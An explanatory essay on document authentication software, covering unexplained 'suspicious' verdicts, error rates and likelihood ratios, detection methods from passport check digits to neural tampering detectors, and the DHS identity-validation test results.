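# Relying on machine verdicts about document authenticity when no reasons are given

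## What an unexplained verdict on a document is

Document authentication software examines a file or a photograph of a document and returns a verdict, such as "genuine", "suspicious" or "forged". Often the user receives only this label. Banks use the software to check proof of income, landlords to check pay stubs, and border agencies to check passports.

Suppose a lender's software marks an applicant's bank statement "suspicious". The loan officer sees only that word. The applicant, who downloaded the statement from her bank that morning, asks what is wrong with it, and he can't tell her. He calls the software vendor's support desk, where the staff can confirm the verdict but don't know what in the statement caused it.

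Landlords can buy much the same arrangement as the invented lender's. TenantTech, which provides software for handling rental applications, sends applicants' pay stubs and bank statements to Snappt, a checking company that usually answers within three minutes. TenantTech's *Snappt Integration Guide* lists three verdicts: Passed, Insufficient Documentation and Failed. Leasing staff can look up the reason for an Insufficient Documentation verdict, most often a scan or a merged file. Snappt displays no reason for a Failed verdict. The status of the applicant and everyone applying in the same group automatically changes to "Denied: Edited Docs". An applicant who objects can email Snappt, which reports the result of a second review within one business day.

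People and institutions can also return bare verdicts. *DRN-6094320* is a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, the UK body that settles complaints against financial firms. It concerns a landlord who applied to Virgin Money for a mortgage in February 2024. A check returned the verdict that someone had altered his bank statement, and the bank recorded a marker against him with Cifas, a fraud prevention agency whose database other lenders consult. A year later he sent an identical copy of the statement, and it passed the same check. Virgin Money had kept no record of the first check and could not tell whether it had made a mistake or received wrong information. The decision leaves open whether the check involved software.

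### Four questions under one word

"Authentic" covers at least four questions, and a verdict may be right about one of them while its reader takes it to settle another.

One question a verdict may answer is whether somebody altered a genuine document. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for logging in and proving identity online, is drafting a certification scheme for software that checks identity documents. Its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026) defines tampering as a digital or physical change that leaves a genuine document "materially different" from the evidence of identity originally issued. Changing the date of birth meets this definition, but cropping the margin of a scan does not, because the evidence stays the same.

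Another question is whether the whole document is a counterfeit, which FIDO Alliance defines as an attempt to reproduce a genuine document outside the authority that issues it. A search for an altered patch may find nothing in a counterfeit, because no part of it was genuine to begin with. The Council of the EU's *PRADO FAQ*, a guide for people who inspect identity and travel documents, lists counterfeiting separately from altered personal details and substituted photographs. It also lists stolen blanks, which fit neither description well because the paper and printing are genuine but the authority never decided to issue the document. FIDO Alliance's tests do not currently cover forgers with access to the production of genuine documents.

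Another question is authorship, meaning whether the named person wrote or signed the document. Archivists treat this as a matter of a record's identity, and *Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* distinguishes it from whether anyone has falsified or improperly changed the record. Either problem can easily occur without the other. A will can carry a forged signature even if nobody has changed it since it was made, and someone can swap a page in a contract after both parties have signed it.

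The newest question is whether a generative model, a program that produces new text or images from patterns in its training data, made the document. The answer doesn't establish whether the document is authentic. If a job applicant has a chatbot draft her letter, then reads and signs it, the letter is machine-made but authentically hers. A forger can use an ordinary image editor instead of a generative model. Vendors' categories don't follow the question closely either. LlamaIndex's *Overview of Verify*, the documentation for a document-checking service, describes one score for tampering and another for "synthetic fabrication", which covers documents that somebody generated or otherwise fabricated as a whole. A high fabrication score suggests that the whole document is fake but doesn't show whether a model helped make it.

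A document can pass all four questions and still state falsehoods. Duranti (2004), writing on electronic records, calls a record authentic if it is what it purports to be and nobody has tampered with it, and reliable if it can stand for the facts it is about. In her account, the record's creator is responsible for its reliability. *The logic of archival authenticity* reports a similar separation in ISO 15489, the international standard on records management. Suppose an employer issues a real payslip with an inflated salary to help an employee get a mortgage. A system that returns "genuine" has made no error, because nobody has altered, counterfeited or mis-signed the payslip, but the lender is still misled about the applicant's income.

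### Scores, thresholds and errors

A verdict is usually based on a numerical score. ID Analyzer, a service for checking identity documents, computes a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood that an image contains forged elements. It recommends a threshold of 0.5, above which the system issues a forgery warning. A document that scores 0.51 therefore gets the same warning as one that scores 0.98, while one that scores 0.49 gets none. A user who sees only the warning cannot tell whether the score was borderline or high.

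The verdict also depends on how the threshold is applied. ID Analyzer scores each word on a document separately for forged text and issues a warning if any word scores above 0.5. If genuine documents had 300 words each, and every word had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring above 0.5, about 26% of those documents would trigger a warning.

A detector can go wrong in two directions. Suppose that the lender receives 1,000 bank statements, of which 50 are forged. The base rate, the share of forgeries among the documents that actually arrive, is then 5%. The false acceptance rate is the share of forged documents that the system passes as genuine; at 10%, five of the 50 forgeries get through. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine documents that the system rejects as forged; at 10%, it turns away 95 of the 950 honest statements. Ten per cent is the ceiling that FIDO Alliance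 sets for both rates in its draft, as an example value still under discussion. (Its false rejections include genuine documents that the system could not read at all, so its measure is a little wider than the one here.)

If the lender raises the threshold, the software rejects fewer honest statements but passes more forgeries. An error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the threshold. The FIDO Alliance requires one fixed threshold throughout a test, and a vendor that wants a certificate at two settings must submit two products.

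The likelihood ratio combines the two rates by dividing the probability of a verdict if the document is forged by its probability if the document is genuine. In the example, 90% of forged statements and 10% of genuine ones receive the verdict "forged", so the ratio for that verdict is 9. The ratio for the verdict "genuine" is one ninth. A verdict with a ratio of 1 would carry no information, since forged and genuine documents would receive it equally often.

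Base rates are hard to find because a vendor can count only the documents it flags, not the ones that are forged. Resistant AI's *Global Document Fraud Report 2026* (2026) says that 9.08% of documents showed high-risk markers in 2025. The company, which sells fraud detection, describes this as nearly one document in ten with evidence of deliberate tampering. But the share of documents flagged equals the share forged only if the software misses as many forgeries as it flags honest documents. The lender's software above rejects 45 forgeries and 95 honest statements, or 14% of everything it receives, when only 5% is forged.

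Vendors can mean opposite things by "false positive". In Ping Identity's *PingOne Verify and documentation authentication*, the manual of an identity-checking product, it means a forged document that the system passes as valid. ID Analyzer advises customers to raise certain thresholds for scanned images "to prevent false positives", meaning genuine scans that trigger a warning. Both usages make sense because a "positive" is whatever a test looks for, and Ping Identity tests for validity while ID Analyzer tests for signs of forgery. But a buyer who compared the two products on their "false positive rate" would be comparing how often one accepts forgeries with how often the other rejects genuine documents. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" are safer terms because their meanings don't depend on what the test looks for.

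### How the reasons go missing

Sometimes a vendor cannot give reasons for a detector's verdict because none exist in human-readable form. Many detectors are neural networks, programs that put an image through millions of multiplications and additions, using settings learned from labelled examples. An engineer can print out every number in the calculation, but none of them need correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise, such as a wrong typeface in the date.

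In other cases, a reason exists but the system's owner withholds it, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to avoid teaching forgers what to fix. Alloy, which sells identity-decision software to financial firms, makes the second argument in *What level of transparency should you have with rejected applicants?* It says that fraudsters call after a refusal and use whatever they learn in their next attempt, and that even knowing the stage at which an application failed can help them. The company therefore recommends hiding the details from customer service staff too, since a caller might persuade an employee to reveal them. When a support desk can't explain a verdict, its staff may have been deliberately denied the details.

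Alloy cites its clients' experience but gives no figures, so it is unclear how much forgers gain from such calls. The argument is plausible, but it justifies only limited secrecy, because Alloy also wants the reason kept on file for auditors and a way for wrongly refused customers to prove who they are. A verdict can therefore be explained to one person and not to another. Lemonway's *What are the reasons for a KYC document’s rejection?*, a help page for business clients, describes such an arrangement ("KYC" stands for "know your customer", the identity checks that financial firms carry out). Lemonway's reviewers write down why they rejected a document, and the client can read the note but the client's own customer cannot. Virgin Money's missing record is a worse case, because by the time anybody asked, the bank had nothing left to disclose, even to the ombudsman.

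An outsider often cannot tell whether a vendor has no reason or is withholding one. TenantTech explains a Failed verdict as "conclusive proof" that someone altered the document or produced it from an illegitimate source. A person should be able to state proof of that sort, which suggests that Snappt has reasons and withholds them. However, Snappt's *Document Fraud Detection* advertises a predictive model that checks over 10,000 features of each document, and such a model may produce a score without an explanation in words. The difference matters to the applicant because the vendor could at least share a withheld reason with an independent reviewer in confidence.

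The remaining possibility is harder to notice because the user does receive a reason, but one that didn't produce the verdict. Suppose a detector rejects a statement because hidden data in the file names an image editor. A separate language model, given the verdict and the page, then writes that the figures in the balance column look misaligned. When the officer inspects the column, he trusts the verdict more if the figures look slightly off and less if they look fine, even though their alignment played no part in it. An explanation is faithful only if it names what produced the verdict, and fluent wording is not evidence that it does.

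Vendors increasingly attach explanations to their verdicts. Ping Identity gives "Document appears to be a photocopy" as a typical failure reason. LlamaIndex supplies a plain-language summary and, where it can, marks the regions of the page that contributed to the result, which is known as localisation. It also tells users that a finding does not establish authenticity on its own, and recommends source checks and human review for decisions with serious consequences. That advice is sensible, but only a test can show whether the summary describes the computation or merely fits its result.

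### Reasons and track records

When a vendor cannot or will not explain a verdict, it usually cites its accuracy record instead. Snappt claims "99.8% accuracy in detecting fraudulent documents". This is the vendor's own figure, and it may refer only to forgeries, in which case it doesn't measure false rejections. Software that rejected every document would detect 100% of forgeries. Even if an independent laboratory had confirmed excellent accuracy on both forged and genuine documents, the applicant with the "suspicious" statement would know that the software is usually right, but not what it had found in her statement.

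A track record is evidence about a class of verdicts. It equally supports every verdict that gives the same label from the same system, including the wrong ones. A reason is about a single document, so someone can check it against that document and perhaps refute it. A track record is still useful without reasons. People sensibly rely on thermometers they could not explain, because thermometers have a good record in similar conditions. But a track record cannot help anyone find out whether the verdict on a particular document is one of the wrong ones.

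The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5142306* shows what a reason adds to a verdict. Principality Building Society asked a mortgage applicant, Mr R, for six months of bank statements as evidence of his income. He filtered his online transactions to show only his salary payments, printed the page and sent it in. Principality checked the page with his bank and learned that the information did not match. It concluded that he had altered the document and reported him to Cifas. His own bank then closed his account. Cifas reviewed the report and upheld it.

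The ombudsman looked into what had failed to match. The printed page gave the balance just after each salary payment, whereas Principality had compared it with the balance at the end of the day, after bills and transfers had gone out. Every figure on the page was correct. As long as the finding was simply "does not match", Mr R could only say he was honest, as a forger would also have done. Once it became "these balances differ from the closing balances", his full statements resolved it. Even good statistics on how often such mismatches turn out to be fraud would have continued to count against him.

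A verdict that comes with reasons can also be wrong. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6110487*, the lender Nationwide believed that a customer's document, apparently from a utility company, was false because it had an inconsistent layout, grammatical errors and out-of-date contact details. These reasons gave the customer, Mr S, something to answer, and the ombudsman invited him to send bank statements showing his payments to the company. He said that he could not provide them and had no plausible explanation why. His failure to answer strengthened Nationwide's case, which it could not have done if Nationwide had only called the document "suspicious". But real companies also send badly written letters with old telephone numbers on them. How far the grammatical errors count against Mr S depends on another likelihood ratio, which is how much more often such errors appear in forgeries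 than in the company's genuine letters.

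## How detection systems reach a verdict and which reasons each can give

How well a system can explain a verdict depends on what it measures. Some software compares two entries that should agree and can report that they don't. Other software adds up thousands of numbers that don't correspond to any named feature. A commercial product may run several methods and merge the results, so a verdict such as "suspicious" can mean that the figures don't add up, that the pixels contain a faint pattern, or both.

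### Rule checks

A rule check tests a document against a written rule. For example, a passport's photo page has two lines of capital letters, digits and "<" signs at the bottom, called the machine-readable zone. Several entries there end with a check digit, which a machine can recompute from the characters before it. *Specifications Common to all MRTDs* (machine-readable travel documents), part of the passport standard of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, sets out the calculation. The machine multiplies the characters from left to right by 7, 3 and 1, repeating these weights as needed. It then adds the products and divides the sum by 10, and the remainder is the check digit.

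Someone born on 12 August 1974 has the entry 740812:

| Digit | 7 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | |
| Product | 49 | 12 | 0 | 56 | 3 | 2 | 122 |

Dividing 122 by 10 leaves 2, so the passport shows 7408122, with 2 as the check digit. If somebody changes the year from 74 to 64, the first product drops from 49 to 42 and the sum to 115, which requires a check digit of 5, but the passport still shows 2. The software can report this mismatch as the complete reason for its result, because nothing else affected it, and an officer can repeat the sum by hand. The rule detects every change to a single digit, because such a change shifts the sum by 7, 3 or 1 times a number from 1 to 9, which is never a multiple of 10. The lower line of a passport also ends with a digit computed from the document number, the dates and some other entries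 together, so after the year is altered, two check digits no longer match.

However, the reason identifies the mismatch but not its cause. ICAO says check digits are meant to confirm that a machine has read the data correctly, and a misreading is the obvious innocent cause. If glare makes the camera read the 8 as a 3, the software works from 740312, gets a sum of 87 and calculates that the check digit should be 7. An officer who knows the reason can look at the page and see the 8, but one who sees only "suspicious" doesn't know what to check. Issuing states also make mistakes. They can publish lists of their own documents that deviate from the standard, and ICAO lets whoever relies on such a document decide how to treat it.

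A correct check digit is only weak evidence that a passport is genuine, because the rule for calculating it is public. The identity-checking company Didit points out in *MRZ Explained* that check digits detect errors and are not signatures.

Other rules compare one part of a document with another, or with a second document. Genuine documents can fail these rules for more innocent reasons, because the same fact can be written correctly in several ways. In the machine-readable zone, an apostrophe disappears, a hyphen becomes "<", and the letter Ñ can become NXX, so Cañon becomes CANXXON. ICAO counts 32 ways of writing the Arabic name Mohammed in Latin letters. A rule that requires the name on a passport to match the name on a bank statement letter for letter will reject many honest people, although they can at least be told why.

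Rules can also cover appearance. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of detectors for identity documents, describes early ones that measured the height, slant and thickness of characters, or the alignment and spacing of lines. Such a detector can report that one line of text sits lower than its neighbours, but a fold in the paper or a new layout unknown to the rule's author can also cause this. Das and colleagues say these methods are interpretable and need few resources, but find them weak against skilled forgeries and unfamiliar templates.

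### Digital signatures and passport chips

Unlike a check digit, a digital signature requires a secret number, called a private key, that only the issuer holds. The issuer's software condenses the data into a short fingerprint, called a hash, which for practical purposes changes whenever the data change. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

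Modern passports carry a chip that holds the printed details and the photograph in numbered data groups. The chip also stores a hash of each group, and the issuing state signs the list of hashes. Microblink's *ICAO Doc 9303*, a vendor's guide to the passport standard, explains that a machine built to the standard can verify the signature without knowing how the issuing country designs its passports. If a check fails, the software can name the data group, for example by reporting that the photograph on the chip doesn't match the hash that the state signed. A successful check shows that the data are the ones the state signed, but not that the person holding the passport is its owner. Only some chips have the protection against cloning that Didit mentions.

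A chip check can also end without a result if the chip is broken or the border agency lacks the certificate containing the issuing state's public key. The software has found nothing wrong in either case, so it should return "could not check" rather than "check failed". A system with only two verdicts has to give one of them to a document with a broken chip. Many remote checks never read the chip, because the customer sends a photograph and, as Das and colleagues note, reading a chip requires special equipment.

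PDF files can also carry digital signatures. The signing program hashes the whole file except the space reserved for the signature, and any later change to the hashed part makes verification fail. The software can then report that the file has changed since a named party signed it, but not necessarily which words changed. Some failures are harmless. A viewer may report an unknown signer only because the signer's certificate isn't on its trusted list. A second person may have signed the document after the first, or filled in a field left open for them. PDF allows such additions at the end of the file, and a careful checker can report that the signed version is intact and describe what was added later.

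The digital signature is part of the file and is lost when the document is printed. Suppose the loan applicant's bank signs its statements, but the lender's website rejects the original file, so she prints her statement and scans it. The scan shows the same figures but no longer carries the signature, which was her best evidence that she hadn't altered them.

### Evidence inside the file

Even an unsigned PDF contains evidence about its history. The format stores a page as separate objects, such as pieces of text, fonts and images, with instructions for placing them. The file's metadata usually includes the program that made it and the times it was created and last changed.

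Suppose the metadata of the applicant's bank statement show that the bank's system made the file at 9.02 on Monday and that an image editor saved it at 21.40. The software can give this reason in one sentence, and the applicant can answer it. Perhaps she blacked out her account number before sending the file. Programs that merge files or shrink them for upload often write their own names into the metadata, and printing from a browser makes a new file with a new date. The metadata alone do not distinguish these edits from an applicant raising the salary shown on her statement.

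A file's revision history can give a far more specific reason. PDF lets a program save changes at the end of the file and leave the earlier content in place, so checking software can rebuild the earlier version and compare it with the current one. If the salary was £1,840 in the earlier version and is £2,840 now, the officer can see the alteration itself, which can be decisive. But programs can also save a highlighted line or a completed form field this way, so the existence of two versions is weak evidence on its own. Finding no earlier version means little, because not every file keeps one.

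Fonts and other objects fall somewhere between the two. A PDF often includes only the characters of a font that the document uses. If most of a column of figures uses one font object and the closing balance uses another, the software can flag the balance and name both fonts. It might also find an image covering text. Either finding could result from forgery or from ordinary document production. Banks assemble statements from templates that use several fonts, and scanners that make pages searchable store invisible text with the page image. To judge the finding, the lender needs to know how the same bank's genuine statement files are constructed.

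Combining these reasons into one score can make a verdict hard to explain. Even if each of the 10,000 features that Snappt advertises were as easy to understand as the date a file was saved, a model that weighted them all together could return a score that no short list of features accounts for.

### Traces in the image

A photograph or scan of a statement has no PDF fonts or revisions to inspect, so the software has to examine the pixels. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, leaves useful traces because of how it saves space. It divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 numbers, called DCT coefficients, which measure patterns from coarse to fine. It then rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size, which is larger when compression is stronger.

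The rounding leaves a record of earlier compression. If a coefficient is 37, a first compression with a step of 10 stores it as 40, and a second with a step of 6 turns the 40 into 42. A single compression with a step of 6 would have given 36. Over a whole page, the double compression produces the values 0, 12, 18, 30, 42, 48 and 60 but skips 6, 24, 36 and 54. In practice the gaps are less clean, because the computer also rounds the pixels between the two compressions. If one patch of the page contains the missing values, its compression history differs from that of its surroundings, and somebody may have pasted it in. A pasted patch may also keep its old block boundaries, out of line with those of the page.

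Software can make similar comparisons using noise and resampling. Every camera or scanner adds small random variations to an image, and a patch from another device may have more or fewer of them. Resizing computes new pixels as averages of old ones, which makes neighbouring pixels depend on each other in a regular way. In each case the software can give a reason such as "this area has a different history from the rest of the page". A forensic specialist can test that statement, but the loan officer has to take it on trust. *Enhancing Tampered Text Detection through Frequency Feature Fusion and Decomposition* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) describes the tampering that frequency methods uncover as invisible to the naked eye. So if the officer enlarges the area and sees nothing odd, he has learned little about whether the software is right.

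*From Sharp Eyes to Expert Mind* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of edit, which leave different traces. Text pasted from another image can differ from the page in noise or compression history, but text copied from elsewhere on the same page shares its font, lighting and compression statistics with its new surroundings. Comparing these features therefore reveals much less about text copied within a page.

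Genuine documents acquire the same traces in everyday use. A phone app that flattens a curled page stretches some parts more than others, so the resampling varies across the page even though nobody has altered a word. An employer's logo may have gone through JPEG compression years before someone placed it on the payslip. An applicant without a printer may photograph her statement on a laptop screen, which adds moiré, the wavy interference between the screen's grid and the camera's. Das and colleagues list moiré among the marks of a screen attack, in which a fraudster shows the camera a picture of an identity card instead of the card itself. Moiré is good evidence that the camera was pointed at a screen, which matters a great deal for an identity card but hardly at all for a bank statement that exists only online.

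Scanning and messaging can also erase traces. Printing and scanning a page gives the whole surface the noise and compression of one device. Messaging apps commonly shrink and recompress pictures, which weakens older patterns and adds new ones. Lin and colleagues report that blurring, added noise and recompression can make the signs of tampering invisible to the eye. "No traces found" is therefore a much weaker finding for a picture that has passed through three phones than for a fresh scan.

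### Learned detectors

In the methods so far, a person chose what to measure, whereas a learned detector is a neural network that derives its measurements from examples. The simplest kind assigns a label to the whole image. Das and colleagues describe a two-stage system in which one network separates digitally composed images from the rest and another sorts the rest into real, printed and screen-displayed documents. The label "screen-displayed" is a partial reason, because the user learns from it what kind of problem to look for, but the system doesn't show where on the page the evidence lies.

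Other networks mark where a document was altered. In *Towards Robust Tampered Text Detection in Document Image*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the Document Tampering Detector, whose design later systems have reused. To create training examples, they started with 50,562 document images and had a program move or replace text, choosing pieces of similar size and colour so that the results looked realistic. This gave them 170,000 tampered images and a record of which pixels had changed. During training, the computer repeatedly compared the network's output with that record and adjusted the network's settings to reduce the difference.

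The finished detector takes an image of 512 by 512 pixels and processes it along two routes. The visual route applies convolutions, which slide small grids of learned weights across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. This produces a coarser map with a list of numbers at each point that respond to features such as edges and textures. The frequency route starts from the DCT coefficients of the image's brightness and the table of rounding steps. It condenses them into a map where each point represents one 8-by-8 block, so a break in the block pattern has a definite location.

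The detector then joins the two lists of numbers at each point and reweights them. A transformer, a type of network that relates different parts of its input to one another, compares areas of the page at increasingly coarse scales. A decoder then passes information back and forth between the coarse and fine maps, which Qu and colleagues liken to a person zooming in and out of a suspicious spot. The detector outputs a probability of tampering for each of the 262,144 pixels and applies a threshold of 0.5 to turn the probabilities into a black-and-white mask.

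A simplified example shows why the detector's sum cannot be translated into a stated reason. Suppose that for one pixel the last layer receives three numbers, 2.1, 0.6 and 0.7, and multiplies them by the learned weights 0.9, −1.4 and 0.5. The products add up to 1.4, which a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−1.4), converts into a probability of 0.80, so the detector marks the pixel as tampered. In a rule check, the 2.1 might be a misalignment in millimetres, which the software could report. Here it is the output of an earlier layer, which combined many other numbers from the layers before it. The real detector has about 66 million adjustable settings. Training rewarded the network only for a correct mask, so the numbers it computes along the way need not match anything people have words for.

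When Qu and colleagues tested their network without the frequency route, its F-score, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly marked pixels, fell from 0.79 to 0.67. Compression evidence therefore helps the network detect tampering across many documents, but the mark on this applicant's balance might still have come mainly from the visual route.

The mask gives only a location. *ForensicHub* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares four published document detectors and lists a mask as the only output of each. *TextSleuth* (2024) criticises detectors for altered text for working in an "unreliable black-box manner" and being unable to put the basis of their judgement into words. A location is still useful, because an officer who knows that the software marked the closing balance can ask the bank about that figure. Tests are needed to determine whether such maps show what drove the output.

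Someone must also decide how to turn a map of pixels into a verdict on the document. *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (Koltsov, Vatolin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry that used a later version of the Document Tampering Detector. The team set the threshold at 0.40, discarded very small regions and drew a box around each remaining one. They chose 0.40 because it gave the most accurate boxes on forged test images. That is a sensible way to choose a threshold for finding altered words, but it does not measure how many genuine documents would be given a box. The team relied on a later stage to remove false boxes.

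Some false alarms have causes that no applicant could guess. The detector accepts only small square images, so Koltsov and colleagues cut each page into tiles. When the edge of a tile cut through a word, the detector often marked the fragment as tampered. To fix this, the team ran the detector four times with the tiles in different positions and kept only what it marked every time. Without this step, the only reason for flagging a genuine word could be where the software had cut the page.

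Image quality is a more familiar cause. Wong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ADCD-Net*, criticise existing document detectors for a lack of robustness. In *Document Tampering Detection*, a public demonstration of one such model, Hedi warns of false alarms on low-quality scans. Qu and colleagues tried to prepare their network for ordinary compression by training it on images compressed up to three times, with mild compression at first and stronger compression later, but never below 75 on JPEG's 100-point quality scale. A picture that a messaging app has compressed more heavily than that is outside the range the network was trained on.

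### Models that answer in words

Multimodal models can read a document and answer in sentences, so they appear to solve the problem of verdicts without reasons. Such a model converts small squares of the image into lists of numbers, processes them together with the user's question and generates a reply word by word. This suits it to detecting errors of meaning. For example, it may detect that a payslip is dated 31 June, or that a statement's opening balance and transactions don't add up to its closing balance. The officer can check either point himself without knowing anything about the model, and in this respect the reason is as good as a failed check digit.

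The model can still be wrong about what is on the page. It may misread a digit, or read 03/04 as 4 March when the bank means 3 April. It may also flag something unusual but genuine, such as the clumsy grammar that made Nationwide doubt Mr S's utility document. These mistakes do less damage than a detector's because the model's reply usually contains enough detail for someone to find them.

Lin and colleagues give two reasons why multimodal models miss fine traces. An altered character fills only a tiny part of the image, so it is easily lost in the rest of the page. Developers also train these models mainly to connect pictures with meanings, which rewards recognising an 8 but not noticing how its edge differs from those of its neighbours. A model may therefore write confidently about pixel-level evidence that it can barely detect.

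Developers have responded by joining multimodal models to specialised detectors, and how they join them determines what the explanations can be about. According to Lin and colleagues, a separate detector in *TextSleuth* first finds a suspicious region, and the multimodal model then explains it. The multimodal model therefore contributes little to the finding.

Koltsov and colleagues give their language models a larger role. The tampering detector proposes regions, which the software draws on the page as numbered red boxes. A model called the Filterer selects which boxes to keep and gives each a provisional type of forgery. Another, the Semantic Detective, receives the remaining boxes and a transcript of the page, checks for errors of meaning and writes the report. The team also tried giving the Filterer the detector's heat map, but the plain boxes worked better. The models therefore receive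 the locations the detector flagged but none of its compression measurements. If the report cites a mismatched font, that description comes from the models' own examination of the page, so it may be correct without explaining why the detector flagged the region.

The training adds a further doubt. The team gave a larger "teacher" model the true location of each forgery and a correct report, and used it to generate examples of reasoning. The smaller models then learned to imitate its arguments. An automatic filter removed examples containing phrases such as "the mask shows", which would have revealed that the teacher had been given the answer. This is a reasonable way to teach a model what a good report contains, but it means the smaller models learned from arguments that were generated with the conclusion already supplied.

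Lin and colleagues instead train the early layers of the multimodal model to represent images as a specialised detector does, then discard the detector. Detection and explanation are therefore no longer split between two models. But their model is designed to return a judgement and the coordinates of the altered text, which give the same information as a mask in a different format.

### Signature verification

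Checking who signed a document means comparing the questioned signature with ones the person is known to have written. A deep network can turn each signature image into a list of several hundred numbers, and the distance between two lists is the score. As with the tampering detector, an individual number in the list need not mean anything. Software can highlight the strokes that influenced the network most. But Diaz, Ferrer and Vessio (2023) argue in *Explainable offline automatic signature verifier to support forensic handwriting examiners* that most handwriting examiners lack the knowledge to explain such a network in court.

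Their own system uses measurements with a physical meaning, such as the outline of the signature, the width of strokes in four directions, and the texture that the ink leaves on the paper. In the version they prefer, the distance between two signatures is the sum of the differences on each measurement. An examiner can therefore see how much each measurement contributes and find, for instance, that the diagonal strokes account for most of the distance. In their tests, these features did about as well against skilled forgeries as general-purpose deep networks.

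The system is "explainable" only to a degree. It computes 2,400 numbers for each signature, and in the combined score that Diaz and colleagues report, three quarters of the weight falls on a group that measures how the image's brightness changes from one area to the next. An examiner can understand how the computer obtained these numbers, but they don't describe the handwriting as directly as a statement such as "the loop of the g is too narrow".

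To judge whether a distance is large, the system also compares the questioned signature with a background collection of other people's signatures. It reports −2 log(d₂/d₁), where d₂ is the distance from the questioned signature to the nearest known signature of the claimed writer, and d₁ is the distance to the nearest signature in the background collection. The result is zero if the distances are equal and positive if the questioned signature is closer to the claimed writer's. For example, if d₂ is 2 and d₁ is 5, the result is about 1.8 with natural logarithms.

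Diaz and colleagues call this number a likelihood ratio. Unlike the likelihood ratio defined earlier, it compares distances rather than probabilities and rises as the signature looks more genuine. A result of 1.8 therefore does not mean that anything is 1.8 times as probable. Obtaining an ordinary likelihood ratio would require running the system on many signatures of known origin and counting how often genuine and forged ones score around 1.8.

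The system also reports two probabilities, which need similar care. The first estimates how often a signature from the background collection would score at least as well as the questioned one. A very low figure makes a chance resemblance unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against deliberate forgery, because the people in the collection were signing their own names and not imitating anyone. The second estimates how often the claimed writer's known signatures would score no better than the questioned one. A low figure can have an innocent cause, such as an injured hand or an awkward writing surface, especially if all the known signatures were written at a desk in one afternoon. When the bank has only one known signature, the system cannot compute this probability, because a single example does not show how much the writer's signature varies.

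## Tests of detectors on documents of known origin

Testers measure how often a detector is wrong by giving it documents of known origin and counting the mistaken verdicts. This black-box method doesn't require them to understand how the software works, so it suits both rule checks and neural networks. Obtaining forgeries is harder. In the 2024 version of its requirements, the FIDO Alliance lets laboratories use pictures of physically altered identity cards but excludes the cards themselves until it is clear whether a laboratory may legally obtain them.

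### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

In one part of the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven commercial systems that judge from smartphone photographs whether a US identity card is genuine. The forensic laboratory of DHS's own investigators helped supply fake cards for the Rally. DHS published the results under numbers instead of the vendors' names. The trade publication Biometric Update covered them under the headline *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

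For each error rate, DHS set a limit and a stricter goal. Microblink (2026), which took part as system 6, gives the limit as 10%. The goals must lie between the results that met them and the results that missed them. That puts the goal for false rejections somewhere between 0.6% and 3.15%, and the goal for false acceptances between 0.88% and about 5.7%. (DHS calls its limits "thresholds", but they are pass marks for the test, not the cut-offs that detectors apply to their scores.)

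One other vendor, Incode, has also identified itself. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* gives exact figures for both companies:

| System | Genuine cards rejected | Forged cards passed | System errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | over the limit | just under 5.7% | over the limit |
| 4 | above 97% | above 10% | within the limit |
| 5 (Incode) | 0.6% | 13.79% | 0.03% |
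| 6 (Microblink) | 3.15% | 0.88% | 0% |

Only system 6 stayed within the limit for both false acceptances and false rejections. According to the totals in Biometric Update, systems 1, 2 and 7 all accepted too many forgeries, and two of them also rejected too many genuine cards. Six of these seven commercial systems did worse on at least one type of error than the lender's software in the first section, which had a rate of 10% for both.

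The gap between the two named vendors is too large to be due to chance. Out of every 1,000 forgeries, Microblink's system passed about nine and Incode's about 138. But a rejection by Incode's system is stronger evidence of forgery. It rejected 86.21% of the forged cards and 0.6% of the genuine ones, so it was about 144 times as likely to reject a forged card as a genuine one. For Microblink's system the ratio is about 31. A pass from Microblink's system is stronger evidence that a card is genuine, because it was about 110 times as likely to pass a genuine card as a forged one, compared with about seven times for Incode's. A bank whose staff re-examine every rejected card would probably prefer Microblink's system, since staff can correct false rejections but would never see the forgeries that pass. A company that refuses people automatically and loses little to each fraud might reasonably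 choose Incode's.

System 4 rejected more than 97% of the genuine cards but fewer than 90% of the forgeries, so reversing its verdicts would have given better results than following them. Failures to process the cards can't be the main cause, because its system errors stayed within the limit. Someone may have set its threshold far too high or too low, or connected it to the test wrongly. An officer who saw only its verdicts would have no reason to suspect a fault, and might conclude from the many rejections that nearly all his customers were criminals.

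Microblink's webinar announcement, *Separating Signal from Noise*, claims that nearly half of the systems did no better than chance. System 4 fits that description, but a system can miss both limits and still do far better than chance, as one with error rates of 15% in each direction would. Microblink competes commercially with the other entrants, so its claim needs support from the full figures for systems 1, 2, 3 and 7.

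### What counts as an error, and on which cards

Neither Biometric Update nor Microblink states whether a genuine card that caused a system error in the Rally also counted as a false rejection. Microblink explains system errors as failures to process a document, and FIDO Alliance similarly defines a separate rate for attempts where the system fails to capture a usable image. The question hardly matters for the two named vendors, which had almost no system errors, but it could matter a good deal for system 3, the only one over the limit. Some of the genuine cards in its false rejection rate may have been cards it failed to read and never classified as fake. A vendor could fix failures to read with better instructions for taking the photograph, whereas a detector that reads a genuine card and still classifies it as forged needs different work.

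Accounts of the test cards also conflict. Biometric Update mentions identity documents from Maryland and California, while Microblink describes more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington DC. If most of the cards came from two states, the results would be weak evidence of how well the detectors work on an Ohio licence, which has its own layout, typefaces and background printing.

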